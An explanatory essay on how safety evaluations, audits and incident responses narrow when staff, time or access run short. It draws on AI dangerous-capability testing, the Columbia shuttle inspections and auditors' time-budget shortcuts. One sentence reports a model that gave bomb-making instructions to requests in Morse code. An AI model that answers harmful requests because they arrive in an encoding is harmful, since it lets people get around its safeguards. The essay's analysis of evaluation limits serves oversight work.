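# How Safety Evaluations and Incident Responses Narrow When Resources Are Short

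## What it means for a safety check to narrow

Organisations that build or run hazardous technology check it by testing it before use, opening their records to auditors, and investigating failures and repairing the damage. Each check starts from a plan of what people will examine and how closely. When staff or time run short, people can examine fewer things, or examine them less closely, while still using the same name for the check and the same words to report a good result.

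In a hypothetical case, a team plans 20 checks on a new system, but two weeks before the deadline the manager cuts the list to 12. The team completes all 12, and the manager writes "100% complete" at the top of the report. That is true of the shorter list, but the team completed only 60% of the original plan, and a reader who never saw that plan can't work this out. If the eight dropped checks were the important ones, even 60% overstates how much of the job the team did.

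Intended scope is the questions, systems, period and depth that a standard, plan or promise commits a check to cover, which in the example is the 20 checks. Effective scope is what the check actually covered, at the depth it reached. In the example that is 12 checks at most, since a check rushed through in an hour instead of a day counts for less than the plan assumed. Scope drift is a fall in effective scope over time while the check keeps its name and claimed purpose. A team that runs 20 checks this year, 16 next year and 12 the year after, under the same title, has let its scope drift. Coverage is the share of a fixed list of intended checks that people carried out, weighted by importance and depth. The list has to stay fixed because the manager got to 100% by shortening the list along with the work.

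Much of this vocabulary comes from auditing. ERA's *Audit scope*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives the definition in the quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015, where scope is the "extent and boundaries of an audit", generally meaning its locations, organisational units, activities and processes. *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, a chapter of an older edition of the US Government Auditing Standards, defines an audit's objectives as the questions that auditors seek to answer from evidence, and its scope as the subject matter, records, period and locations that they will examine to do so. On this view, 12 checks can be plenty for a modest question, but it is a problem to reduce the evidence without also narrowing the question.

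### Four kinds of check

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy that makes losing control of a system more likely. Evaluators give the model tasks in one of these areas and score its responses.

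*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A test records only performance, so to learn about competence, testers have to draw out the most the model can do. This work is called elicitation. Testers might fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), rework their prompts many times, or connect the model to tools. If they do little of this, a low score could mean that the model is weak, or only that they didn't draw out what it can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls a dangerous capability that exists but escapes the test a false negative. Even thorough elicitation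 leaves some doubt. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. One system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties tests of this kind to required safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model. If a shallow evaluation misses such an ability, the developer sees no threshold crossed and adds no safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these policies partly on whether elicitation, the testers' attempt to draw out a model's abilities, matches the effort that likely attackers would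 make. One policy scored 75% on that criterion. It named its techniques and linked effort to attackers' resources, but the graders wanted to know what resources it assumed, and specifics such as the computing power for fine-tuning.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper uses "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation, and "verification" to mean confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The audits it proposes include both, and have four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells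 them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. What a reader can conclude from an audit therefore depends greatly on its level.

Incident response begins after something has gone wrong, or seems to have. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use a legal definition of an incident. In short, it is an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break security rules. They group the response under the headings detect, respond and recover, which come to six steps in practice:

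1. Detect. Staff monitor networks, machines and user activity for signs of trouble.
2. Triage. Someone makes a first review to confirm that an incident has happened, and estimates how severe and how urgent it is.
3. Contain. Responders stop the incident from spreading, for instance by moving an infected computer to an isolated network.
4. Investigate. They establish the sequence of events, the root cause and how far the damage extends.
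5. Notify. They inform affected customers, regulators, the police or others, as law and contract require.
6. Restore. They rebuild systems from clean backups, confirm that everything works, and write up what they learned.

The steps overlap and compete for the same people. Nelson and colleagues point out that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal operations. They also say responders should search for signs of intrusion both on the machines they know the attacker targeted and on other likely targets. If responders skip the search of other likely targets, or do it superficially, they may underestimate the incident, which can then continue indefinitely where nobody is watching.

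Containment means any measure that stops a system under test, or an incident in progress, from affecting anything outside its permitted environment. For example, testers who ask a model to attack a practice network need to keep it inside that network.

### Where scope can shrink

Counting checks, as in the 20-to-12 example, detects only one kind of narrowing. A check has several dimensions, and any one of them can shrink while the others stay the same.

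A safety check narrows most obviously when it covers fewer threats. Evaluators who meant to test for biological, cyber and autonomy risks may test for only the first two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the omission of relevant abilities first among the ways that evaluation fails, ahead of testing under too narrow a range of conditions.

A safety check can also narrow in which systems, and which versions of them, the testers examine. A model can behave differently once its developer connects it to tools and memory, so testers may learn little about the product by testing the model alone. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing conclusions about the risk of a whole system from one part examined in isolation. Developers also keep working on a model during testing. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much in the weeks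 before release that the evaluators' version is too different from the one the public gets.

Financial and government auditors can narrow an audit by covering a shorter period, such as one quarter's transactions instead of a year's. In AI, the period after the check matters as much as the period under review. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds.

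Depth is harder for outsiders to see, since a shallow test can have the same title and list of topics as a deep one. In AI evaluations, depth largely means elicitation, which takes time. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but they usually lack time to design new tests, build the supporting software a model needs for long tasks, or rerun tests that failed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

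A safety check can also narrow by becoming less independent. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguish first-party audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, from second-party audits by customers or other interested parties and third-party audits for certification or regulation. A company that replaces an outside examiner with its own staff may run exactly the same tests, but the results are weaker evidence for anyone who doubts the company, because the people judging the system now work for those who want to release it. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can also have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of an outside examiner's work.

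The last dimension is which questions the examiner may answer. An outside team might be allowed to report whether a model completed certain tasks but not to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The information evaluators receive also limits what they can answer. In the most restricted arrangement that Charnock and colleagues describe, the company gives evaluators yes-or-no statements about its internal tests, from which they can learn whether the company's findings agree with theirs but not how the company reached them.

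### Proxies

A safety check can also narrow even when every item on its list is completed. This happens when evaluators replace a hard measurement with a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for what they want to know. If the team in the example had kept all 20 checks but replaced eight practical tests with questionnaires, it could still have reported 20 out of 20 checks completed.

AI evaluation relies heavily on proxies. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing language models, examines three common proxies for dangerous capability and finds a different fault in each. A test of hazardous knowledge overstates the risk, since a model may be able to supply the facts but still refuse to. The refusal rate can understate the risk, because a model that refuses most dangerous requests may give usable help on the few it answers. A score for the harmfulness of answers covers only the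 questions the model answered. These measures also use different units, so adding them into a single safety score would be meaningless.

Some things can't be measured directly, and using a proxy isn't dishonest in itself. But a proxy can stop working while people still rely on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It also discusses saturation, where the leading models score so close together that a test hardly separates them, and cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. A saturated test may still be valid, but small differences in its scores are much weaker evidence of real differences in ability, so an evaluator who runs the same test with the same care every year can learn less from it each time.

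### What can run short

The five resources that matter most are skilled staff, calendar time, money, computing power and access. They are poor substitutes for one another. An organization with enough money can eventually hire more people, but it cannot train a specialist in biological weapons in a few days, and a larger team does not delay a launch date. Computing power limits how often evaluators can repeat a test to see whether a result was due to chance, and how much fine-tuning they can do.

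Access differs from the other four because somebody else controls it. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators question the model and read its answers, grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings and some ability to fine-tune it, and white-box access gives a full view of the internals. Deeper access allows more kinds of tests but raises the risk that trade secrets or the model itself will leak. It also takes up the developer's staff time, since someone has to set up safeguards and supervise the evaluators. A staff shortage at the developer can therefore leave outside evaluators with less access. It is harder to tell how much narrowing comes from such shortages and how much from a manager's wish for a quick approval.

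### Declared narrowing, silent narrowing and prioritisation

Declared narrowing is a reduction of scope that the people responsible state, date and explain to those who rely on the result. Auditors have long done this. In its *Independent Auditor's Report* on the US government's accounts for fiscal years 2024 and 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told the President and Congress that it could not give an opinion on the main consolidated statements because of weaknesses in financial controls and limits on the scope of its own work. For smaller cases, *Narrowing Audit Scope for Quick Response Audits*, training material from Graduate School USA, advises auditors who need to limit their scope further to consider refining the objective. For example, auditors who can examine only one quarter should limit their question to that quarter.

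Silent narrowing is a reduction that the people who rely on the result do not hear about. If the manager in the example had written "12 of 20 planned checks complete; eight dropped on 3 May for lack of staff" and listed the eight, the team would have done no more testing, but the reader could have decided whether 12 was enough. The same narrowing can be declared to one audience and silent to another, as when a company tells its board everything and the public nothing. Telling the public less is sometimes defensible. Brundage and colleagues accept shortened or redacted reports for outsiders where details are sensitive, while boards and executives get the full version. A redacted report can still include the number of planned checks that nobody ran.

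Prioritisation means putting effort where the risk is greatest, and every sensible organisation does it. Nelson and colleagues advise that, because resources are limited, responders should rank incidents by factors such as how critical the affected systems are, what the attacker has done so far and how easily the organisation can recover, instead of taking them in order of arrival. ISO also lists a risk-based approach among its principles of auditing. If the manager had ranked the 20 checks by risk, dropped the bottom eight and given the spare hours to the other 12, the team might have learned more about the dangers that mattered than by hurrying through all 20. If the manager had instead dropped the eight slowest checks, the report would still show 12 ticks, but the work would be much worse.

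Whether a cut was wise is a separate question from whether it was disclosed, but disclosure helps answer it. Outsiders who can see which checks were dropped, and why, can challenge how the checks were ranked. Rankings deserve to be challenged because they rest on what people believed about the risks before they looked, and skipping a check produces no evidence that it was safe to skip.

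## NASA's inspections and the loss of the shuttle Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Sixteen days earlier, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and breached the heat shielding on the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) treats NASA's management of the shuttle programme as a cause equal to the foam. The investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, so the report gives a detailed history of how NASA routinely inspected shuttles between flights and how it responded to a suspected fault during a flight.

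### Fewer staff and fewer inspections

NASA began cutting the shuttle programme's costs in 1991, less than three years after flights resumed following the 1986 Challenger accident. In 1994 the White House budget office added to the pressure by insisting that NASA pay for any overrun on the International Space Station out of its human spaceflight money. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that part of the budget. Contractors and members of Congress resisted closing any of NASA's centres, so the agency saved mainly by shrinking the shuttle workforce.

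In 1996 NASA also contracted out much of the daily shuttle work to United Space Alliance, a company jointly owned by Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Its staff took over many safety and other inspections that NASA employees had done. NASA still decided whether to launch, and it oversaw the contractor through surveillance and audits. The company had to meet the contract's safety conditions before it could earn performance fees, and it could keep 35 percent of any savings.

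After this change, NASA sharply reduced its government mandatory inspection points, the steps in the work that a government inspector has to check. The table gives the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's before-and-after figures. For the Kennedy Space Center, where workers prepared the shuttles for launch, the Board published only the percentage.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
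| Shuttle budget request | $4.128 billion (fiscal 1993) | $3.208 billion (fiscal 2003) | down 22%, or about 40% in purchasing power |
| NASA staff on the shuttle | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) | down 55% |
| Contractor staff on the shuttle | 26,310 (1993) | 15,744 (2002) | down 40% |
| Government inspection points, Kennedy | – | – | down more than 80% |
| Government inspection points, Marshall | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 (2002) | down 72% |
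| Contractor inspections, Marshall | 821,000 (1990) | 461,000 (2002) | down 44% |

The Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the shuttle's engines, boosters and fuel tank. In 1990 it had one government inspection point for about every 17 contractor inspections, and by 2002 it had one for about every 34. Inspections had become fewer and less independent of the contractors.

The first cuts reflected a view that NASA had overreacted to the Challenger inquiry and that its many layers of safety inspection had become bloated and costly. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, favoured a management approach in which internal checks and balances are considered unnecessary and workers are responsible for the quality of their own work. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended reducing the safety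 and quality organisation, and thought this would not make the shuttle less safe.

Some of the duplication was deliberate. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton in 1995 that NASA had always used two engineering teams there, one from the government and one from the contractor, to catch each other's errors. He conceded that this was expensive but thought it was the main reason for the shuttle's success. If the first team rarely makes a mistake, the second team's work will nearly always look redundant, and no one can tell from a run of safe flights whether it is. NASA's own Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel also criticized the Kraft committee's assumption that the shuttle was mature, which it thought suggested complacency.

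However, a 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the early savings came mostly from efficiencies that did not significantly affect what the programme could do. Staff at Kennedy also confirmed to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that some required inspections were redundant or unnecessary.

Despite the 80 percent cut, NASA did to some extent keep the inspections that mattered most, because inspectors still checked nearly every task in the most critical categories. But the same staff said the list left out numerous critical items, and NASA had no requirement to review it routinely. Managers usually changed it only after an obvious problem, as in 1999, when they added wiring inspections after a short circuit shut down two of Columbia's engine controllers. Warwick, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, quotes Board member Stephen Turcotte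 as saying that inspection points change as aircraft age, and that the shuttle programme had no such practice. For two years, staff at Kennedy asked for a final review of each main engine before it went to the shuttle for installation. Managers repeatedly refused for lack of staff, and NASA's quality office held an "informal" review instead.

The inspections that remained also produced few recorded rejections, only 20 in 141,127 inspections between October 2000 and March 2003, a rate of 0.014 percent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this statistically improbable, and technicians and inspectors doubted it too. Managers at Kennedy had discouraged inspectors from rejecting a contractor's work and told them to help fix faults instead, which left no record of the faults. The low rate mostly reflected how seldom inspectors used the rejection stamp, though it could have been mistaken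 for a sign of good workmanship. The investigators concluded that it was impossible to determine how often errors occurred, or on which items. They also found that parts stamped "ground test only" had flown.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that these faults in quality assurance were unrelated to the loss of Columbia but could contribute to a future accident. The inspection figures are still good evidence that NASA's inspections had narrowed.

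### How foam loss became a maintenance matter

The shuttle's design specification barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, and the heat shielding only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, a tiny amount of energy. On the first flight, in 1981, debris hit Columbia so many times that workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam kept coming off the tank, on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had photographs.

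Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where the shuttle joins the tank. When NASA first saw a loss there, in 1983, it logged an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that before the next launch someone had to resolve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. The managers responsible closed the case by reporting that workers had repaired the shuttle's tiles. Their paperwork didn't mention fixing the cause of the damage.

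In 1990 NASA began to describe foam loss as a "turnaround" issue, meaning one to be repaired between flights. Two years later a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off the ramp, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office called the damage an accepted flight risk, while another said the foam loss was not a safety issue. Accepting a risk means acknowledging that it exists, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers came to confuse accepted risks with problems that were not safety issues. The Board linked this history to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance".

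NASA still held a formal review before every launch, but its concern about foam had narrowed. Engineers had first asked whether foam could endanger the shuttle, but later the main question was how much repair work it would cause. Safe landings seemed to justify the change, although they provided little evidence about what a larger piece, or a piece that hit a weaker spot, would do.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a chunk of the ramp hit one of the booster rockets and left a gouge about four inches wide and three inches deep. NASA's photographic analysts recommended logging another in-flight anomaly. Managers instead assigned an "action", a less serious category they had never before used for a known loss from the ramp, and asked the fuel tank project to find the cause and propose a remedy. The answer was due on 5 December, after the next planned launch, and managers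 then extended the deadline until after Columbia's planned return. Because programme rules did not require open actions to be discussed, the documents for Columbia's readiness review contain nothing about the October strike.

Before the flight in between, managers heard an argument for launching based largely on past success. Two of its claims were wrong, because the slides implied that the ramp's design had not changed when it had. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The office combined data for the left ramp with data for the right one, which had never been seen to lose foam. It omitted three earlier losses and counted flights without usable pictures as flights without losses. The investigators later estimated that losses occurred on about one flight in ten.

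### The response during the flight

Ground staff saw the strike when they reviewed the launch film the next day. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, then had to estimate the damage without seeing it.

Engineers assessed the tiles with Crater, a mathematical model that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate. They had calibrated it on small projectiles, and before this flight they normally used it for small debris such as ice. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger in volume than the pieces used to validate the model. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small debris, but those tests could not show whether it would also overestimate damage from debris hundreds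 of times larger.

Crater was a poor substitute for looking at the wing in this case, partly because it dealt with tiles, whereas the fatal breach was in a reinforced carbon panel on the wing's front edge. Pictures of the shuttle in orbit would have been more direct evidence, and engineers tried to get them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped a request to the Defense Department for images after she looked for a formal requirement and found none.

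The engineers needed images to find out how bad the damage was, but managers wanted them to show first that it was bad enough to need images. Managers treated the lack of proof as grounds for not getting images, when it should have prompted them to investigate further. NASA normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but now those who suspected danger had to show that it was unsafe.

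NASA had handled an earlier debris strike differently. In 1988 debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, and on the second day in orbit Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks and found a tile missing. Hot gas might have burned through there during re-entry if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be underneath. Columbia carried no robotic arm on its last flight, so its crew could not use that method, but managers also declined to request pictures from outside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board worked out a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home, so the images could have been useful even if they had shown severe damage.

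### Money, schedule and culture

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed years of resource constraints among the organisational causes of the accident, along with schedule pressure and a culture that relied on past success and stifled differences of opinion. It said there was "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safe operation. Early reviewers had considered the cuts healthy. By 2000, however, NASA recognised that it had cut too many staff, and an independent team warned that some technical areas were only "one-deep". The Board ultimately concluded that the programme "was operating too close to too many margins". It found no evidence that consolidating contracts under one firm had by itself added technical risk, though it had made communication harder.

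The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked schedule pressure to NASA's decisions about foam. NASA wanted to launch a section of the space station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, which meant flying ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board found that the evidence supported the workforce. After the October foam strike, delaying the next flight beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and caused NASA to miss the Node 2 date. According to the Board, these constraints appear to have influenced the decision to fly.

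Schedule pressure narrowed other checks too. In December 2002, the shuttle programme's manager showed NASA's head a chart that listed reduced structural inspection requirements among the steps taken to regain time. Shortly before Columbia's launch, tests showed that several rings attaching the boosters to the fuel tank were too weak to meet the required safety factor of 1.4. To keep to the schedule, the chair of a launch meeting lowered the requirement to 1.25, which the rings met. The chair made this change after a cursory briefing, without a full technical review.

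Budget pressure also helped set the schedule. The station was $4 billion over its projected budget in 2001, and the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation until it could show that it was keeping to its costs and dates. The February date came from a plan to save money by flying only four shuttle missions to the station a year. Tight budgets therefore probably affected the foam decision, but mainly through the deadline rather than a shortage of inspectors.

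The refusal to get images is harder to explain by a lack of resources. NASA had engineers who wanted to investigate and had asked for help. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that management's belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle, and the need to keep on schedule, outweighed their concerns. Extra inspectors at Kennedy would not have changed management's belief.

### What investigators could reconstruct

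Investigators established with great confidence that the foam was the physical cause. Five separate lines of analysis supported this conclusion, including the sensor data, the debris and the launch film. Columbia had carried a recorder with readings from hundreds of sensors, and searchers recovered some 84,000 pieces, about 38 percent of the shuttle.

The record of foam loss was less complete. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board made NASA review its old pictures, NASA found two more losses from the ramp, in 1992 and 1994, that nobody had noticed at the time, bringing the total to seven. Only 72 of the 113 flights had pictures good enough to judge the left ramp, so the estimate of one flight in ten is based on those 72. Slides, hazard reports and minutes showed how managers had classified each known loss and how they had postponed the last deadline. For the October 2002 strike,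 however, the mission's logs and management minutes contain no discussion of the debris.

A team of 445 people examined about 16,500 work documents covering Columbia's preparation and maintenance. They calculated an accuracy rate of 99.75 percent but found 310 cases of work steps left open in paperwork that should have passed three or more layers of review. The team could count these errors because the paperwork existed, but there was often no record to count when a Kennedy inspector had let a contractor quietly fix a fault instead of rejecting the work.

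## Financial audits under time budgets

The Columbia investigators could count the inspections NASA had dropped, but they learned much less about what an individual inspector does when time is short. Researchers have studied this question in financial auditors since the 1970s. In a financial audit, outside accountants check whether a company's published accounts contain errors large enough to matter to investors. They divide the work into small steps and sign off each one in a file, so the file should show exactly what they did.

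### How a budget leads to shortcuts

An audit firm's fee limits the hours it can spend on a client without losing money. Managers and seniors (the auditors who supervise the daily work) divide those hours among the tasks. Staff record the time they spend on each task, and the firm compares it with the budget.

Suppose a junior auditor has to compare 60 invoices with delivery records, at ten minutes each. That takes ten hours, but the budget allows six. The junior can ask for more time, which means admitting to an overrun. Researchers have recorded four other ways out:

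- Premature sign-off. The junior marks the step as done without finishing it, or without doing it at all.
- Accepting a weak explanation. One invoice has no delivery record, the client's bookkeeper says the paperwork must have got lost, and the junior leaves it there.
- Shrinking the sample. The junior checks 36 invoices instead of 60.
- Unrecorded hours. The junior checks all 60, does four hours of the work at home, and records six.

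Signing off early, accepting weak explanations and checking smaller samples all reduce the scope of the audit, and the reduction is usually hidden because the file still shows the step as completed. When auditors work unrecorded hours, the client may get the full check, but the harm comes the following year. The manager who sets the next budget sees that someone checked 60 invoices in six hours and has no reason to allow more time. The next junior may have no evenings to spare and may sign off early instead. *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms* draws on interviews with partners and seniors at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). It treats underreporting as a way of coping with budget pressure and finds that auditors manipulate their time records in more than one way.

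### What auditors have admitted

Most of the evidence comes from asking auditors about their own work. In an American study, Kelley and Margheim (1990) looked at budget pressure together with auditors' personalities and their supervisors' leadership styles. Their work raised the possibility of an inverted U, in which shortcuts become more common as a budget tightens but less common once it is very tight. Perhaps auditors stop trying to meet a budget they consider hopeless. The sample was only 88, though, so the decline at very tight budgets would depend on a few people's answers.

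Otley and Pierce (1996), in *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms*, sent a postal survey to every audit senior in three of the six biggest firms in Ireland and received about 260 responses. The seniors reported premature sign-off, underreporting of time and other acts that lower audit quality. Pierce and Sweeney call this the largest study outside the United States and describe the reported levels as high. A companion paper, *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), found that shortcuts became sharply more frequent as budgets approached what auditors considered unattainable. This is hard to reconcile with an inverted U, in which the frequency would fall at about that point. The paper also examined why some budgets seem less attainable than others, including what fee the client expects and how much say the senior has in the budget.

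*A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996) questioned newly qualified accountants in Britain and found an "appreciable incidence" of practices similar to premature sign-off. These practices were associated not only with time pressure but also with a firm culture that accepted shortcuts and with work the auditors felt was unimportant. If the auditors were right about what was unimportant, some of these shortcuts were a form of undeclared prioritisation.

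In *The Effect of Risk Misstatement on the Propensity to Commit Reduced Audit Quality Acts*, Coram, Ng and Woodliff describe an experiment on how budget pressure and the risk of an error in the accounts affect an auditor's willingness to take shortcuts. Shortcuts do less harm to an audit when they are limited to areas where errors are unlikely. Holstrom, in *Professional Skepticism and Time Pressure*, lists the experiment among studies in which time pressure can harm audit quality. An experiment isolates the effect of pressure better than a survey does, because the researchers set the pressure. But auditors' answers about a hypothetical audit may differ from what they would do with a real client and deadline.

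In *The Effect of Time Budget Pressure and Dysfunctional Auditor Behavior*, Asriningpuri and Gruben (2021) studied how budget pressure, shortcuts and audit quality relate at a single firm in Indonesia. A study of one firm can't show how common shortcuts are across the profession.

Auditors face deadlines as well as time budgets. An auditor can overrun a budget by working at the weekend, but a filing deadline limits the total time available. Kelly, Margheim and Pattison, in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, found that seniors had experienced deadline pressure more often than budget pressure over the previous year, and most of them found it more stressful. Junior staff had experienced both about equally often. Adding budgeted hours may therefore do little for a senior whose main problem is the deadline.

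### The limits of self-report

These surveys are good evidence that auditors take shortcuts, since auditors have little reason to invent misconduct. They are much weaker evidence of how often auditors do so, because some will hide what they did even in an anonymous survey, and those with the most to hide may not reply. The link between shortcuts and time pressure is also uncertain when the same person reports both, because someone who signed off a step before finishing it may later remember the budget as tighter than it was.

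Auditors may not know how much harm their shortcuts do. *Perceived Adverse Consequences of Quality Threatening Behaviour in Audit Firms* reports interviews with 25 seniors from four of the then Big Five firms in Ireland in 2000. The seniors saw few consequences, partly because they thought shortcuts were hard to detect and partly because they believed conscientious seniors kept shortcuts out of any area that mattered. But if shortcuts are hard to detect, the seniors would rarely have found out when they were wrong about which areas mattered.

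Sweeney and Pierce (2015), in *Audit quality threatening behaviours*, interviewed staff of audited companies. The staff thought they could spot some of the shortcomings in audit work, particularly if they had been auditors. They also perceived few consequences.

### When pressure might help

Some time pressure may improve an audit. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, people perform best under moderate pressure. A time budget forces auditors to decide what matters, when they might otherwise collect a lot of irrelevant detail. Holstrom cites Glover (1997) and Robison and colleagues (2013) as evidence that time pressure can improve audit quality.

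Kelley and Margheim's work suggested a different inverted U, in which auditors take the most shortcuts under moderate pressure. In the Yerkes-Dodson curve, moderate pressure produces the best performance. These could both be true if moderately pressed auditors concentrate better on the steps they complete but also skip more steps.

*Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* tried to explain the conflicting results with a field experiment on 63 public accountants. It started from a version of the Yerkes-Dodson law and found that time pressure had a worse effect on audit effectiveness when tasks were more complex. The researchers had not recruited the firms or the auditors at random, and they acknowledged that their measure of complexity was imperfect. The result suggests that a tight budget is riskier when auditors are judging whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans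 than when they are matching invoices. A firm that cuts every task's hours by the same percentage would therefore do the most harm to its most complex work.

### How the US regulator re-inspects audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, examines the work of firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Its inspectors select some completed audits without the firm's input, read parts of the files and interview the auditors. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in writing, and the firm can respond before the PCAOB decides what to publish.

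The most widely quoted figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, named after a section of the inspection report. An audit has such a deficiency when the firm issued its opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. Some of these deficiencies resemble the shortcuts in the surveys. For example, the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a sample too small for testing one business unit's revenue. At KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) found that one team had done little to test the assumptions behind a valuation beyond reading a memorandum by the client's specialist and comparing some assumptions with the client's own policy.

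Inspections provide evidence about audit work without relying on auditors to confess, but they don't show whether a team was short of time, careless or mistaken about the rules. Inspectors also work from what the auditor kept and what the company has disclosed, without direct access to the company's books, so they could miss a false sign-off if the paperwork looked complete.

Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives combined deficiency rates for the Big Four of 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021, 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, and 20 percent in 2024. The rate fell to 8 percent in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), which covered the results the PCAOB published in August 2026. The years are those of the inspections, and the 2025 inspections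 mostly covered accounts for 2024.

Smaller firms do worse. BDO and Grant Thornton, the other two firms in the August 2026 release, had rates of 34 and 33 percent in 2025. The PCAOB reports a rate across all inspected firms of 46 percent for 2023 and an estimated 39 percent for 2024.

### Why these are not rates for all audits

Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they expect trouble, for instance where the accounting is complex, so the 39 percent deficiency rate can't be applied to all the audits these firms carried out in the period. They choose a smaller number at random, and a specialist "target team" picks a few more to study current risks. In 2025, they chose 48 audits for risk, 12 at random and four through the target team at each Big Four firm.

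The table combines the counts for all four firms from the reports on Deloitte and KPMG, the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), and the PCAOB's 2026 report on PwC.

| Inspection year | Deficient among audits chosen for risk | Deficient among audits chosen at random or by the target team |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
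| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

Inspectors found more deficiencies where they expected them, so the headline rate is probably higher than the rate they would find across all Big Four audits. The randomly selected audits would be a better guide, but there are only 48 a year across the four firms, and the published counts don't separate the deficiencies found in them from those found by the target team.

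Other features of the process lower the rate of findings. Inspectors read only parts of each audit, so an audit with no finding may have a fault in a part they did not read. Auditors may also prepare more carefully for what they expect inspectors to see. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned more hours for accounts they thought inspectors would examine and took hours away from others, even when the risk of error had not changed.

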